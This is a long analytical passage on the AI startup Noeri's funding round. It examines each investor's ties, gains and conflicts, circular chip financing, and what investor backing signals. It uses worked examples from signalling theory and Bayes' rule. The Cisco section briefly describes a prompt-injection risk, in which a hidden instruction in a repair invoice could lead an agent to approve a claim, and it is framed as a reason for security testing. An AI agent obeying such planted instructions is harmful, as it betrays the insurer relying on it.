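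GeekWire reported that Apple paid about $200 million for Turi in 2016. That is almost eight times the $25.3 million Turi had raised, but founders and staff owned part of the company. If the investors held half, they got back about four times their money in under three and a half years. A venture firm would be happy with that return, though it would not come close to paying for a whole fund. Noeri's first announced round is more than four times as large as everything Turi raised, so Noeri has to become a much more valuable company to give its investors the same multiple.

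Madrona is based in Seattle, where Choi and Guestrin both taught at the University of Washington. According to Madrona's *AI & Intelligent Apps*, the firm has invested in AI since 2012, which would make Turi one of its earliest AI companies. Madrona also backed OctoML, which Guestrin advised and which made AI models run faster on different kinds of chips. Nvidia bought the company, by then renamed OctoAI, in 2024.

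In September 2026, Guestrin spoke at Madrona's IA40 Summit, a gathering for companies that build AI applications. According to Wheatley, he argued that one or two companies that own the models can't control the future of intelligence. His argument was much the same as the one in the founders' essay, and he gave the speech about two months before Noeri announced its round. Such events let a venture firm introduce founders to possible customers and other investors, and a founder it has backed before is an obvious choice of speaker.

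Madrona has a small connection to Anthropic too. Jon Turow joined the firm as a partner in 2022, became a venture partner in 2026 and now works on Anthropic's technical team, according to Madrona's profile *Jon Turow*. He still helps Madrona find investments and advises its portfolio companies, but nothing suggests that he advises Noeri. If he did, he would hear about the plans of a company that helps customers depend less on Anthropic, so Madrona has good reason to keep him away from Noeri.

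NEA may have a conflict of interest because it backed a more direct competitor. In 2014, it led an early round in Databricks, a data company that competes with Snowflake. In June 2025, Databricks introduced Agent Bricks, which builds agents from a company's own data, writes tests for them and adjusts them to improve quality or cut costs. A business that keeps its data with Databricks might see little need for Noeri. NEA also invested in Sakana AI, a lab trying to automate AI research, but Sakana is unlikely to compete with Noeri for customers soon.

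### Kindred and Wing

Kindred Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests mostly in very young companies, was an early backer of the AI search company Perplexity. Wing Venture Capital, based in Palo Alto, focuses on technology for businesses. Wing invested in Snowflake in 2014, and Madrona, another of Noeri's venture investors, did so in 2017, long before Snowflake became a strategic investor in Noeri.

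### Nvidia's holdings across the field

Nvidia knows Choi's work firsthand because she led research there and its researchers worked with her on *ToolOrchestra*, the project in which a small model learned to direct larger ones. The company could therefore judge at least part of Noeri's technical approach without relying on a sales pitch. According to Noeri's website, leading research at Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI gave Choi a taste for taking risks and turning research into products.

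But Nvidia invests in many AI companies. The data firm PitchBook counted 67 venture deals that Nvidia joined in 2025, up from 54 in 2024, excluding deals by its separate venture arm, NVentures. Nvidia or NVentures also backed five of the seven 2026 rounds compared earlier: those of Ricursive, Ineffable, Recursive, Mirendil and Noeri. Together these five raised about $2.4 billion, or 65% of the total for all seven, though most of that money came from other investors. Nvidia led none of the five, so each time it bought shares at a price that a venture firm had negotiated.

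Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 valued its shares in private companies at about $3.4 billion, up from $1.3 billion a year earlier. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI. Its accounts give a total for private holdings but don't list every startup, so an investor couldn't tell from them how much Nvidia put into Noeri.

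With these holdings, Nvidia stands to gain from nearly every outcome for Noeri. It owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would benefit if large closed models win, as well as part of Noeri and of Thinking Machines, which sells the Tinker tuning service and would benefit, like Noeri, if companies tune their own models. Nvidia also offers free software, the Data Flywheel Blueprint, that uses records of an agent's daily work to train and test smaller models that could replace the agent's current one. The software is similar to part of Noeri's product, but an engineer has to set it up and decide what to do with the results.

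The effect of Noeri's success on chip sales is harder to predict. Orchestrator cost 70% less per question than GPT-5. If each task also needed 70% less computing, customers would have to run more than three times as many tasks to keep Nvidia's chips as busy. They might, since cheaper agents are worth using on more jobs.

Nvidia also benefits if many companies buy computing instead of a few. The founders hope thousands of organisations will own their AI, which would help Nvidia even if each needs little computing. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from both. But an insurer that trains a model with 8 billion parameters will never design a chip, and it will probably rent whatever its software already supports, usually Nvidia's GPUs.

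### How circular financing works

Critics have another explanation for Nvidia's investments, which is that it pays its customers to buy its products. In circular financing, a supplier funds a company that then spends some of the money on what the supplier sells. With AI chips, it usually goes like this:

1. The chip company buys shares in a startup.
2. The startup spends part of the cash on computing, often by renting GPUs from a cloud company.
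3. The cloud company buys more chips to meet the demand.
4. The chip company reports the sales as revenue, while the shares appear in its accounts as an asset and not as an expense.
5. Strong sales make the whole industry look healthy, which helps the startup raise its next round at a higher price.

Suppose a chip company and a pension fund each invest $100 million in the same startup. The chip company's investment leads to $60 million of extra chip sales. Those chips cost $18 million to make, so the gross margin on them is 70%.

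| | Pension fund | Chip company |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for shares | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra profit on chips | none | $42 million |
| Loss if the startup fails | $100 million | $58 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even, if success makes the shares worth $500 million | 20% | About 12% |

The chip company can reasonably buy shares that would be a bad investment for the pension fund, but only if its investment leads to extra chip sales. If the startup could have raised the money elsewhere and bought the same chips, the investment brought in no new sales, and the chip company needs the same 20% chance of success as everyone else. A startup with famous founders and many willing investors probably would have bought the chips anyway.

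The deal with Anthropic shows why people worry about circular investments. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's and Anthropic's promises came in the same announcement. Even if Anthropic received the full $15 billion and spent it all on the computing, it would have to find the other half from customers or other investors. The deal was therefore partly circular, though the computing could still be worth buying.

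Telecoms equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s. Lucent committed $8.1 billion to financing its customers, and Cisco promised $2.4 billion in customer loans. When many of the customers failed, the suppliers lost both the sales and the loans. Buying shares in a struggling startup puts less strain on it than lending to it, because it doesn't have to repay the money. But the supplier's risk is similar, since its investments lose value at the same time as its orders fall.

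Nvidia rejects the comparison. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, it said it doesn't rely on financing its customers to increase revenue, that the companies it backs raise most of their money from others, and that its strategic investments were small compared with its sales. In the previous quarter, it had invested $3.7 billion and had revenue of $57 billion. It has also said it doesn't require the startups it invests in to use its technology.

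The argument about size is weaker now that Nvidia has committed $40 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, equal to about 19% of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. The lack of a formal requirement to buy Nvidia's chips also proves little, because most AI startups would choose them anyway. But critics still have to show that the customers would have bought much less without Nvidia's money, and demand for its chips has often exceeded supply.

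Nvidia announced on 23 November 2026, a week after Noeri's launch, that its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, effective immediately. Huang has defended the investments publicly.

Noeri is too small to matter to Nvidia's sales. If it spent the whole $110 million on Nvidia's chips, that would equal 0.05% of Nvidia's yearly revenue. Circular financing is a more serious question for Recursive, which has committed $410 million to computing from Amazon. Part of that money may never reach Nvidia, though, because Amazon also rents out its own chips.

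### Why Snowflake would want agents to read more data

Snowflake charges customers mainly for what they use. A company pays a modest amount to store its records and then pays for computing whenever a person or program searches or analyses them. An agent that studies a company's data all day therefore brings Snowflake substantial revenue, whoever built it.

Suppose the insurer keeps its claims on Snowflake and each task requires searches costing 1 cent. At 100,000 tasks a month, the agent adds $1,000 to the bill. If Noeri's system also tests 20 possible changes a month on 5,000 old claims each, the tests add another 100,000 sets of searches and another $1,000. Snowflake earns the second $1,000 even if all 20 changes are useless. The insurer should count this cost when it works out how much Noeri saves.

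The same agent could work with data held on Databricks or on the insurer's own machines, so Snowflake gains most if Noeri's product works especially well with Snowflake's platform. But Noeri would lose possible customers if it favoured one data company. Its system is already neutral between closed and open-weight models, and Noeri would benefit from being neutral about where data is held too.

Snowflake also sells its own tools for building agents and tuning models, under the name Cortex. It announced $200 million partnerships with Anthropic in December 2025 and with OpenAI two months later, to bring their models to its customers. So a Snowflake salesperson could offer the insurer an agent without mentioning Noeri. Snowflake charges for computing either way, so it may not care much which agent the insurer picks.

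Companies can also invest in a startup to get to know it before trying to buy it, or after failing to buy it. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Snowflake had discussed buying Reka AI for more than $1 billion. The talks ended without a deal, and Snowflake invested in Reka's $110 million round the following year. Some strategic investors ask for a right to hear about any offer to buy the startup, which gives them time to make their own. This right can deter other buyers, who don't want to work for months on an offer that the investor might match. Noeri has not disclosed what rights its investors received.

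### Cisco's interest in networks and security

Cisco sells the equipment that connects computers in offices and data centres, and it would sell more if companies ran more AI on their own machines. Noeri's smaller models would make that easier, because a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a single GPU. But a single GPU needs little networking compared with the large clusters on which leading labs train their models, so the gain for this part of Cisco's business is probably modest.

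Security is a better fit for Cisco. In 2024 it bought Robust Intelligence, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and in January 2025 it announced AI Defense, a product for checking and protecting companies' AI systems. An agent that keeps changing needs more checking than a fixed one. If Noeri's system writes a new tool for reading repair invoices, somebody has to make sure that a hidden instruction in an invoice can't make the agent approve the claim. Cisco could sell that test again after every important change.

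Cisco also owns Splunk, which it bought for about $28 billion in 2024. Splunk collects and searches the records that computer systems produce. Those records show what an agent did and where it failed, so they could be useful data for Noeri. Tully, the Menlo partner, ran technology at Splunk before Cisco bought it and might be able to introduce Noeri to people there.

In 2025 Cisco released an open-weight security model with 8 billion parameters, which it built by training one of Meta's Llama models further on security material. Cisco could use Noeri's system for similar work, which would make it a customer as well as an investor.

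Cisco's earlier AI investments were in larger developers. It set up a $1 billion fund for AI startups in June 2024 and named Cohere, Mistral AI and Scale AI as early investments. Cohere and Mistral sell models that businesses can adapt and run on their own machines, so they compete with Noeri for some customers and could supply it with models for others. Cisco also joined Thinking Machines' $2 billion round in 2025, which means two of Noeri's three strategic investors own part of the same competitor.

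### Ties, gains and conflicts compared

Noeri's home page shows the logos of Nvidia, Snowflake and Cisco but mentions no commercial agreement with them. Under such an agreement, Nvidia might supply cheap computing, Snowflake might offer Noeri's product to its customers, or Cisco might use the product. Any of these would be worth more to a young company than a logo, so Noeri would have good reason to announce it. Until it announces one, the business gains in the table are only possibilities.

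| Investor | Type | Earlier tie to the founders | Possible business gain | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Financial, lead | None known | Profit on the shares | Its $14 billion stake in Anthropic |
| Madrona | Financial | Backed Turi and hosted Guestrin's speech | Profit on the shares | A venture partner who works at Anthropic |
| NEA | Financial | Backed Turi | Profit on the shares | Its investment in Databricks |
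| Kindred | Financial | None known | Profit on the shares | None known |
| Wing | Financial | None known | Profit on the shares | None known |
| Nvidia | Strategic | Employed Choi and bought OctoML, which Guestrin advised | More buyers for its chips | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and its own tuning software |
| Snowflake | Strategic | None known | More use of its data platform | Its own tools for building agents |
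| Cisco | Strategic | None known | Sales of security and network products | Its stake in Thinking Machines |

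## What the investor mix can and cannot signal

Noeri has named eight investors and no customers, so outsiders have to judge it largely by its investors. The strength of that evidence depends on how the investors choose companies and what else they wanted from the deal.

### How a signal carries information

The theory of signalling began with Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer can't see how productive people are until some time after they start work. The employer can see other characteristics. Spence called the ones applicants can change, such as education, "signals" and the ones they can't, such as age, "indices".

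A signal helps the employer only if it costs weaker applicants more than stronger ones. In Spence's example, a weaker worker produces 1 unit of value and a stronger worker produces 2. Education doesn't change how much they produce, but each unit of it costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

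| Choice | Weaker worker's pay minus cost | Stronger worker's pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| No education | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 units of education | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

The stronger workers study and the weaker ones don't, so the employer's rule turns out to be right. If the employer asked for only half a unit, the weaker workers would study too, since they would end up with 1.5 instead of 1, and the employer could no longer use a diploma to tell the two groups apart.

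An investor's backing can signal a startup's quality, as a diploma can signal a worker's ability. A good startup passes a demanding investor's checks fairly easily, while a weak one has to approach many more investors or accept a worse price, and may still fail to raise money. An investor who backs almost everyone doesn't separate good startups from weak ones, just as an employer who asks for only half a unit of education doesn't separate able workers from less able ones.

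Spence's employer also finds out how good each worker is and corrects the rule if it was wrong. Venture investors get feedback much more slowly, because a startup can take ten years to succeed or fail. An investor whose judgement is no longer good can therefore keep a good reputation for years.

The names on Noeri's home page could reflect several things besides a signal in Spence's sense:

| Possible meaning | Example from Noeri's round | Value as evidence that the technology works |
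|---|---|---|
| Signal | An investor that usually avoids weak companies chose this one | Depends on how well the investor tells companies apart |
| Endorsement | Menlo praised the founders' research | Low by itself, since Menlo profits if others believe the praise |
| Commercial interest | Snowflake earns more when agents read more data | Low, since even a mediocre product could bring it business |
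| Side effect of who knows whom | Madrona and NEA had backed Guestrin before | Low for the technology, higher for Guestrin's ability to run a company |

An endorsement can be a signal if the endorser has something to lose. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, lists three conditions from earlier research. The endorser must have a reputation at stake, that reputation must be worth more than the endorser could gain from one false endorsement, and the company must give something up to get the endorsement. Menlo has a reputation at stake because founders and pension funds judge it by the companies it picks. Nvidia's reputation depends mostly on its chips, so backing a startup that failed would hardly damage it.

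### Does the round show that the technology works?

A common argument runs as follows:

1. These investors examined Noeri closely.
2. They know the market.
3. They would not invest in a weak company.
4. Their presence is therefore evidence that the technology works.

Venture firms examine companies before investing. In a survey of almost 900 venture capitalists that Paul Gompers and colleagues published in 2020, the average firm spent 118 hours checking a company and called ten references. But there was little to check at a company as young as Noeri. A boom can also make the checking worse. In a theoretical model by Yung (2008), better investment opportunities attract weak entrepreneurs, along with venture capitalists who are worse at screening them. Inexperienced investors are less of a concern in Noeri's case, because Menlo has been investing for decades, and Madrona and NEA had already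 watched Guestrin run a company. Still, their experience can't make up for Noeri's short track record.

The investors' knowledge of the market may not help them judge Noeri's technology. Snowflake probably knows better than most venture firms how much companies spend on agents that search their data. That would help it see that customers want cheaper agents, but not whether Noeri can build them. Nvidia is the strongest counterexample, because it knows some of the technology from its work with Choi on *ToolOrchestra*. But anyone can read that paper, so Nvidia's investment adds to the evidence only if Nvidia also saw something unpublished.

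Investors often back companies that fail, so their participation doesn't guarantee that a company is strong. *Dancing with the Giants* (Wang, 2024) covers 62,065 startups that had each raised more than $2 million. About 19% had failed, 41% had been acquired, 10% had listed on a stock exchange and 30% were still operating independently.

A corporate investor can gain even from a startup that fails. Zhang (2025) found in *From Failure to Innovation* that corporate investors were more likely to cite a failed startup's patents when those patents covered technology new to the investor. Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies tend to start venture arms after their own innovation has weakened, and close them when it recovers. For such a company, buying shares in a startup is partly research spending.

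The most defensible claim is that Noeri's investors, who don't want to lose money, probably thought it was a better prospect than most of the other companies they could have backed. That is some evidence in favour of the company as a whole, rather than its current product. Tiny Speck's investors funded an online game that failed, but they did very well when the company turned its internal chat tool into Slack. Noeri's investors could likewise believe that Choi and Guestrin will find a good business even if the current product disappoints.

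### Why selectivity matters

Bayes' rule shows how much an investment should change someone's estimate:

P(success | investment) = P(investment | success) × P(success) / P(investment)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is therefore the chance that a company succeeds, given that a particular investor backed it.

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose 1,000 startups look for money and 200 of them will succeed, so each has a 20% chance of success before anyone knows who invested. A broad investor backs 80% of the successes and 70% of the failures. A selective investor backs 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures.

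| | Broad investor | Selective investor |
|---|---|---|
| Future successes backed | 160 | 60 |
| Future failures backed | 560 | 80 |
| Chance of success if it invests | 160 / 720 = 22% | 60 / 140 = 43% |
| Chance of success if it declines | 40 / 280 = 14% | 140 / 860 = 16% |

An investment from the broad investor barely changes the estimate, while one from the selective investor more than doubles it. As the last row shows, a refusal from the broad investor lowers the estimate slightly more than a refusal from the selective one, because the broad investor agrees to fund most companies.

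An investor can turn down most companies and still be no better than chance at picking the good ones. Gompers and colleagues found that a typical venture firm invests in about one of every hundred companies it considers. Suppose two firms invest at that rate, each backing ten of the 1,000 startups. One picks six future successes and four failures, so a company it backs has a 60% chance of success. The other picks two successes and eight failures, so a company it backs has a 20% chance, the same as one chosen at random. The strength of the signal depends on the ratio between the share of good companies and the share of bad companies that an investor backs. That ratio is 3 (30% to 10%) for the selective investor in the table and only 1.14 for the broad one.

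Nobody outside these firms can calculate the ratio for Noeri's investors, because they don't publish lists of the companies they turned down. But Nvidia looks closer to the broad investor than the selective one. It or its venture arm backed five of the seven 2026 rounds compared earlier. The Mack Institute's *Corporate Venturing Report* (2025) contrasts Nvidia's Inception programme, a network of almost 20,000 startups, with the usual venture approach of investing in a small portfolio. Joining Inception doesn't mean Nvidia has bought shares, so a startup can advertise a connection to Nvidia that is even weaker evidence than an investment.

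Nvidia may still choose carefully, since it could be backing most of the good companies in a small field. The seven rounds don't show whether it does, because they include only companies that raised money.

### Eight investors are not eight independent opinions

If investors judge a company separately, their decisions add up quickly. It is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and each independent investor multiplies the odds by its ratio:

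- One selective investor: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a 43% chance.
- Two: 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or 69%.
- Eight: 0.25 × 3⁸ ≈ 1,640, or 99.9%.

The last figure is far too high for a six-month-old company with no named customers, because the calculation treats investors who influence one another as independent. Suppose that after the selective investor agrees, a follower joins 90% of the time if the company will succeed and 80% of the time if it will fail. The follower's likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, so its investment raises the chance of success from 43% to 46%, rather than to 69%. If the follower always copies the selective investor, its investment provides no additional information.

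There is good evidence that investors influence one another. Hsu notes that early investors often shape who invests later, through referrals or their reputation. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) found that startups backed by prominent venture firms were more likely to take corporate money. Of the rounds with a corporate investor, 84% also included a venture firm.

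Noeri's investors had many chances to influence one another. Menlo negotiated the price, and the others could reasonably rely on some of its checks. Madrona and NEA both know Guestrin from Turi, so their good opinion of him comes from the same experience. Madrona and Wing were early investors in Snowflake and could have introduced it to Noeri. But Nvidia's knowledge of Choi's research and Madrona's knowledge of Guestrin as a founder come from separate sources. The eight investors therefore probably represent about two or three independent opinions, most of them about the founders.

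Those opinions also rest partly on facts the public already knows. Anyone who raised their estimate of Noeri because Guestrin helped create XGBoost and sold a company to Apple shouldn't raise it again because the same facts impressed an investor. An investor's opinion adds information when the investor has seen something others haven't, such as results from a customer trial.

The list of investors also leaves out those who declined. A startup that approaches enough investors can eventually announce a respectable name. In the invented example, a refusal from a selective investor multiplies the odds by 70% / 90%, or 0.78. One yes and two independent refusals leave a chance of 31%, and one yes and five independent refusals leave less than 18%, below the original 20%. Investors also decline for reasons unrelated to quality, such as owning part of a competitor. There is no sign that Noeri struggled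 to raise money, and it may have turned investors away.

### Do good investors pick winners or make them?

Startups with well-known investors tend to do better. This could be because the investors choose better companies or because they help the companies they choose. If they mainly choose well, their investment in Noeri is evidence about the company as it is now. If they mainly help, the round has improved Noeri's prospects but is weak evidence about whether its product already works.

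Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, tried to separate the effect of venture firms choosing better companies from the effect of helping them. Companies with more experienced investors were more likely to list on the stock market. Sørensen used the fact that a startup's investor depends partly on which other startups and investors are in the market at the time, so companies of similar quality can end up with investors of different experience. Choosing better companies was almost twice as important as helping them, which supports treating an experienced venture firm's choice as a signal.

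The evidence on corporate investors is more mixed. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) examines 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. The 462 with at least one corporate investor produced 26.9% more patents than the others in the three years before listing, and 44.9% more in the four years starting with the year of listing. Other inventors also cited their patents more often. These companies were younger and less profitable on average, so they were not simply more mature.

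To test whether the investors were helping, Chemmanur and colleagues compared companies that were alike in size, research spending and other measurable traits, and found similar gaps. Among private companies, those whose first venture money came from a corporation started with about as many patents as the rest and pulled ahead over the next five years. The advantage was larger when the startup worked in the corporate investor's own field. Corporate investors also waited longer before giving up on a struggling company. Chemmanur and colleagues think help is the likelier explanation but accept that they can't fully rule out selection, since investors may notice promise that doesn't appear in the data.

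More recent research points the other way. According to the OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026), a few large corporations now dominate this kind of investment in highly digital industries, so the older findings need to be re-examined. An OECD working paper, *Corporate venture capital and start‑up innovation in the digital age*, covers 240 corporate investors and more than 44,000 startups. The corporations chose startups that already had many patents. After the investment, those startups' innovation fell relative to that of startups with other venture investors, especially if the corporation came from a highly digital industry. The startups' patents did receive more citations, and the startups were more likely to be acquired, though not by the corporation that had invested in them.

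Both results may be right. Chemmanur and colleagues mainly studied companies successful enough to go public, and their data end before cloud computing. Some of the later decline could also have happened with any investor, if corporations invest just after a startup has filed many patents. The OECD paper is the closer match for Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake, because all three are digital companies. It suggests that strategic investors can recognise technical ability, but gives little reason to expect them to increase it.

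Wang handled the selection problem more cleverly. A corporation often funds its venture arm from its own cash, so a good year in an unrelated division can leave more money for startups, regardless of how good the startups are. Using these changes in cash, Wang found that corporate investment generally made startups less likely to fail and more likely to go public. But before Series A, it made failure more likely. These young startups also produced fewer inventions that could disrupt the corporate investor's own market.

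Wang's explanation is that an early corporate investor often owns a larger stake and has longer to influence the company, with fewer other investors to resist it. Noeri is young enough for this to be a concern, but its investors include five venture firms, one of which led the round, so its strategic investors probably have less control than those in Wang's worst cases.

### What founders pay and what they risk

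Well-known investors can pay less for a startup's shares because of their reputation. Hsu surveyed startups that had taken part in an entrepreneurship programme at MIT and found 51 that had received more than one offer for their first professional round, with 148 offers in total. Comparing offers to the same startup removes differences in quality between startups, which would otherwise make this discount hard to measure.

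Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture firm with a strong reputation, and such firms bought shares at a 10–14% discount. Only 43% of the startups took the offer with the highest valuation. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes one startup that accepted a $12.5 million valuation although another firm had offered more. The chosen firm had done 33 deals in the startup's industry, compared with nine for the higher bidder.

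For a hypothetical company raising $110 million, a 12% discount could lower the valuation before the new money from $500 million to $440 million. The founders and staff would then give up 20% of the company instead of 18%. Founders' willingness to accept the discount shows that they value such investors, but not exactly why. They may want the reputation, introductions to customers or better advice. Most of the startups in the survey raised money during the dot-com boom, when founders had unusually many offers to choose from.

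Corporate investors bring a different risk, because the company with the most useful resources may also be best placed to copy the startup's technology. Katila and colleagues call this the "sharks" dilemma. They studied 4,077 funding rounds at 701 American technology startups between 1979 and 2003. About a fifth of the rounds included a corporate investor. Startups were more likely to take corporate money when they needed a large sum or manufacturing capacity, when they worked in an industry where trade secrets protect inventions well, and when they had already completed other rounds. Strong patent protection made no significant difference, perhaps because a patent reveals the invention.

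This evidence shows what precautions founders take, but not how often corporations copy their startups. One software entrepreneur told the researchers, "I just don't think their interests are with you 100%". Many corporations prefer not to take a board seat, because a director has a duty to the startup that could conflict with the corporation's plans. *Dumb money or smart money*, the Strategic Management Society's summary of an analysis of many earlier studies, reports that startups gain significantly less value from these relationships than the corporate investors.

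Noeri accepted three strategic investors in its first announced round, giving up the protection that waiting would have offered. Nvidia and Snowflake also sell tools that overlap with its product. The founders may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that their advantage lies in skills that are hard to copy from an investor presentation. The risk would be much smaller if they limited what the strategic investors can see, but the terms of the investment are private.

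The exact percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to Noeri. The average round in the research by Katila and colleagues was about $4 million, and many of the startups made drugs, medical devices or electronics. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at an AI company whose researchers publish papers and whose product changes every few months. Sørensen's general finding probably applies best to Noeri, because experienced investors have a reason to compete for good companies in any industry. The findings about manufacturing hardly apply, though access to chips could play a similar role.

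### Four readings of Noeri's mix

One explanation for the mix is that the investors expect Noeri to find business customers quickly, partly through Snowflake and Cisco. If so, some large companies should already be trying the product, and Noeri should soon need people to sell and install it. Menlo and Wing both know the business software market, which fits this explanation. Noeri says it will spend the money on research and technical staff, which fits less well, but it may be waiting for the product to improve before hiring a sales team.

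Noeri might instead have wanted access to chips and data platforms. This would make most sense if it needed computing that money alone couldn't buy or a technical connection to Snowflake that other developers couldn't get, but neither seems likely. At the earlier price of $3 an hour, renting 1,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $26 million, which Noeri can afford, and its researchers' small models need far fewer GPUs than a leading lab's. It could also build a product for Snowflake's customers without selling Snowflake any shares. Early access to new chips or help from Nvidia's engineers would still be useful. That could explain why Noeri wanted Nvidia as an investor, but it doesn't explain the round as a whole.

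Trust in known founders explains more of the facts. It predicts that people who had worked with Choi or Guestrin would invest, that they would do so before the product had a public record, and that they would offer more than a less famous team could raise. Madrona, NEA and Nvidia all had earlier ties to the founders, and the other predictions fit too. The main difficulty is that Menlo led the round without any known tie, but the founders' reputations are public, and Menlo emphasised their research when explaining its investment. Such trust is a sensible reason to invest, but it makes the round weaker evidence about the technology.

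The investors could also be hedging against the large labs by buying a stake that should gain value if their shares in those labs lose it. Menlo and Nvidia both own shares in Anthropic, and Noeri could do well if companies moved work from Claude to smaller models. But a hypothetical $50 million stake in Noeri would have to grow to 29 times its original value to make up for a 10% fall in the value of Menlo's Anthropic shares. The stake could be a cheap bet on a shift to smaller models, but it would protect very little of Menlo's money. Hedging also wouldn't explain why investors without a large stake in a leading lab joined the round.

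Several of these motives can be true at once, and different investors may have different ones. Events before November 2027 could make some of them more believable:

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Noeri names paying customers that aren't its investors, and Snowflake or Cisco starts selling the product | No named customers, and Snowflake promotes only its own agents |
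| Access to chips and data platforms | A deal for reserved or cheap computing, or a product that works first or best on Snowflake | Noeri rents ordinary cloud GPUs and supports Databricks equally well |
| Trust in known founders | Investors pay a higher price in a new round before Noeri shows customers or test results | New investors insist on revenue or independent tests first |
| Hedge against the large labs | Menlo or Nvidia backs several more companies that move customers off closed models | Noeri's main business becomes making Claude and GPT models work better |

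A customer that is also an investor would be weaker evidence than an outside customer, because it has a second reason to buy. If Cisco used Noeri's system in one small team, for example, that might be little more than a favour to a company it partly owns.

A new round would provide better evidence than the November announcement, because by then the existing investors would probably have seen Noeri's accounts, customer trials and failed experiments. It would be a good sign if Menlo and Madrona invested substantially more at a higher price set by an outside firm. Declining a right to invest more would be a bad sign, unless their funds had run out of money. Nvidia's decision would be harder to interpret, since it might buy or decline more shares for reasons unrelated to how well Noeri's system works.
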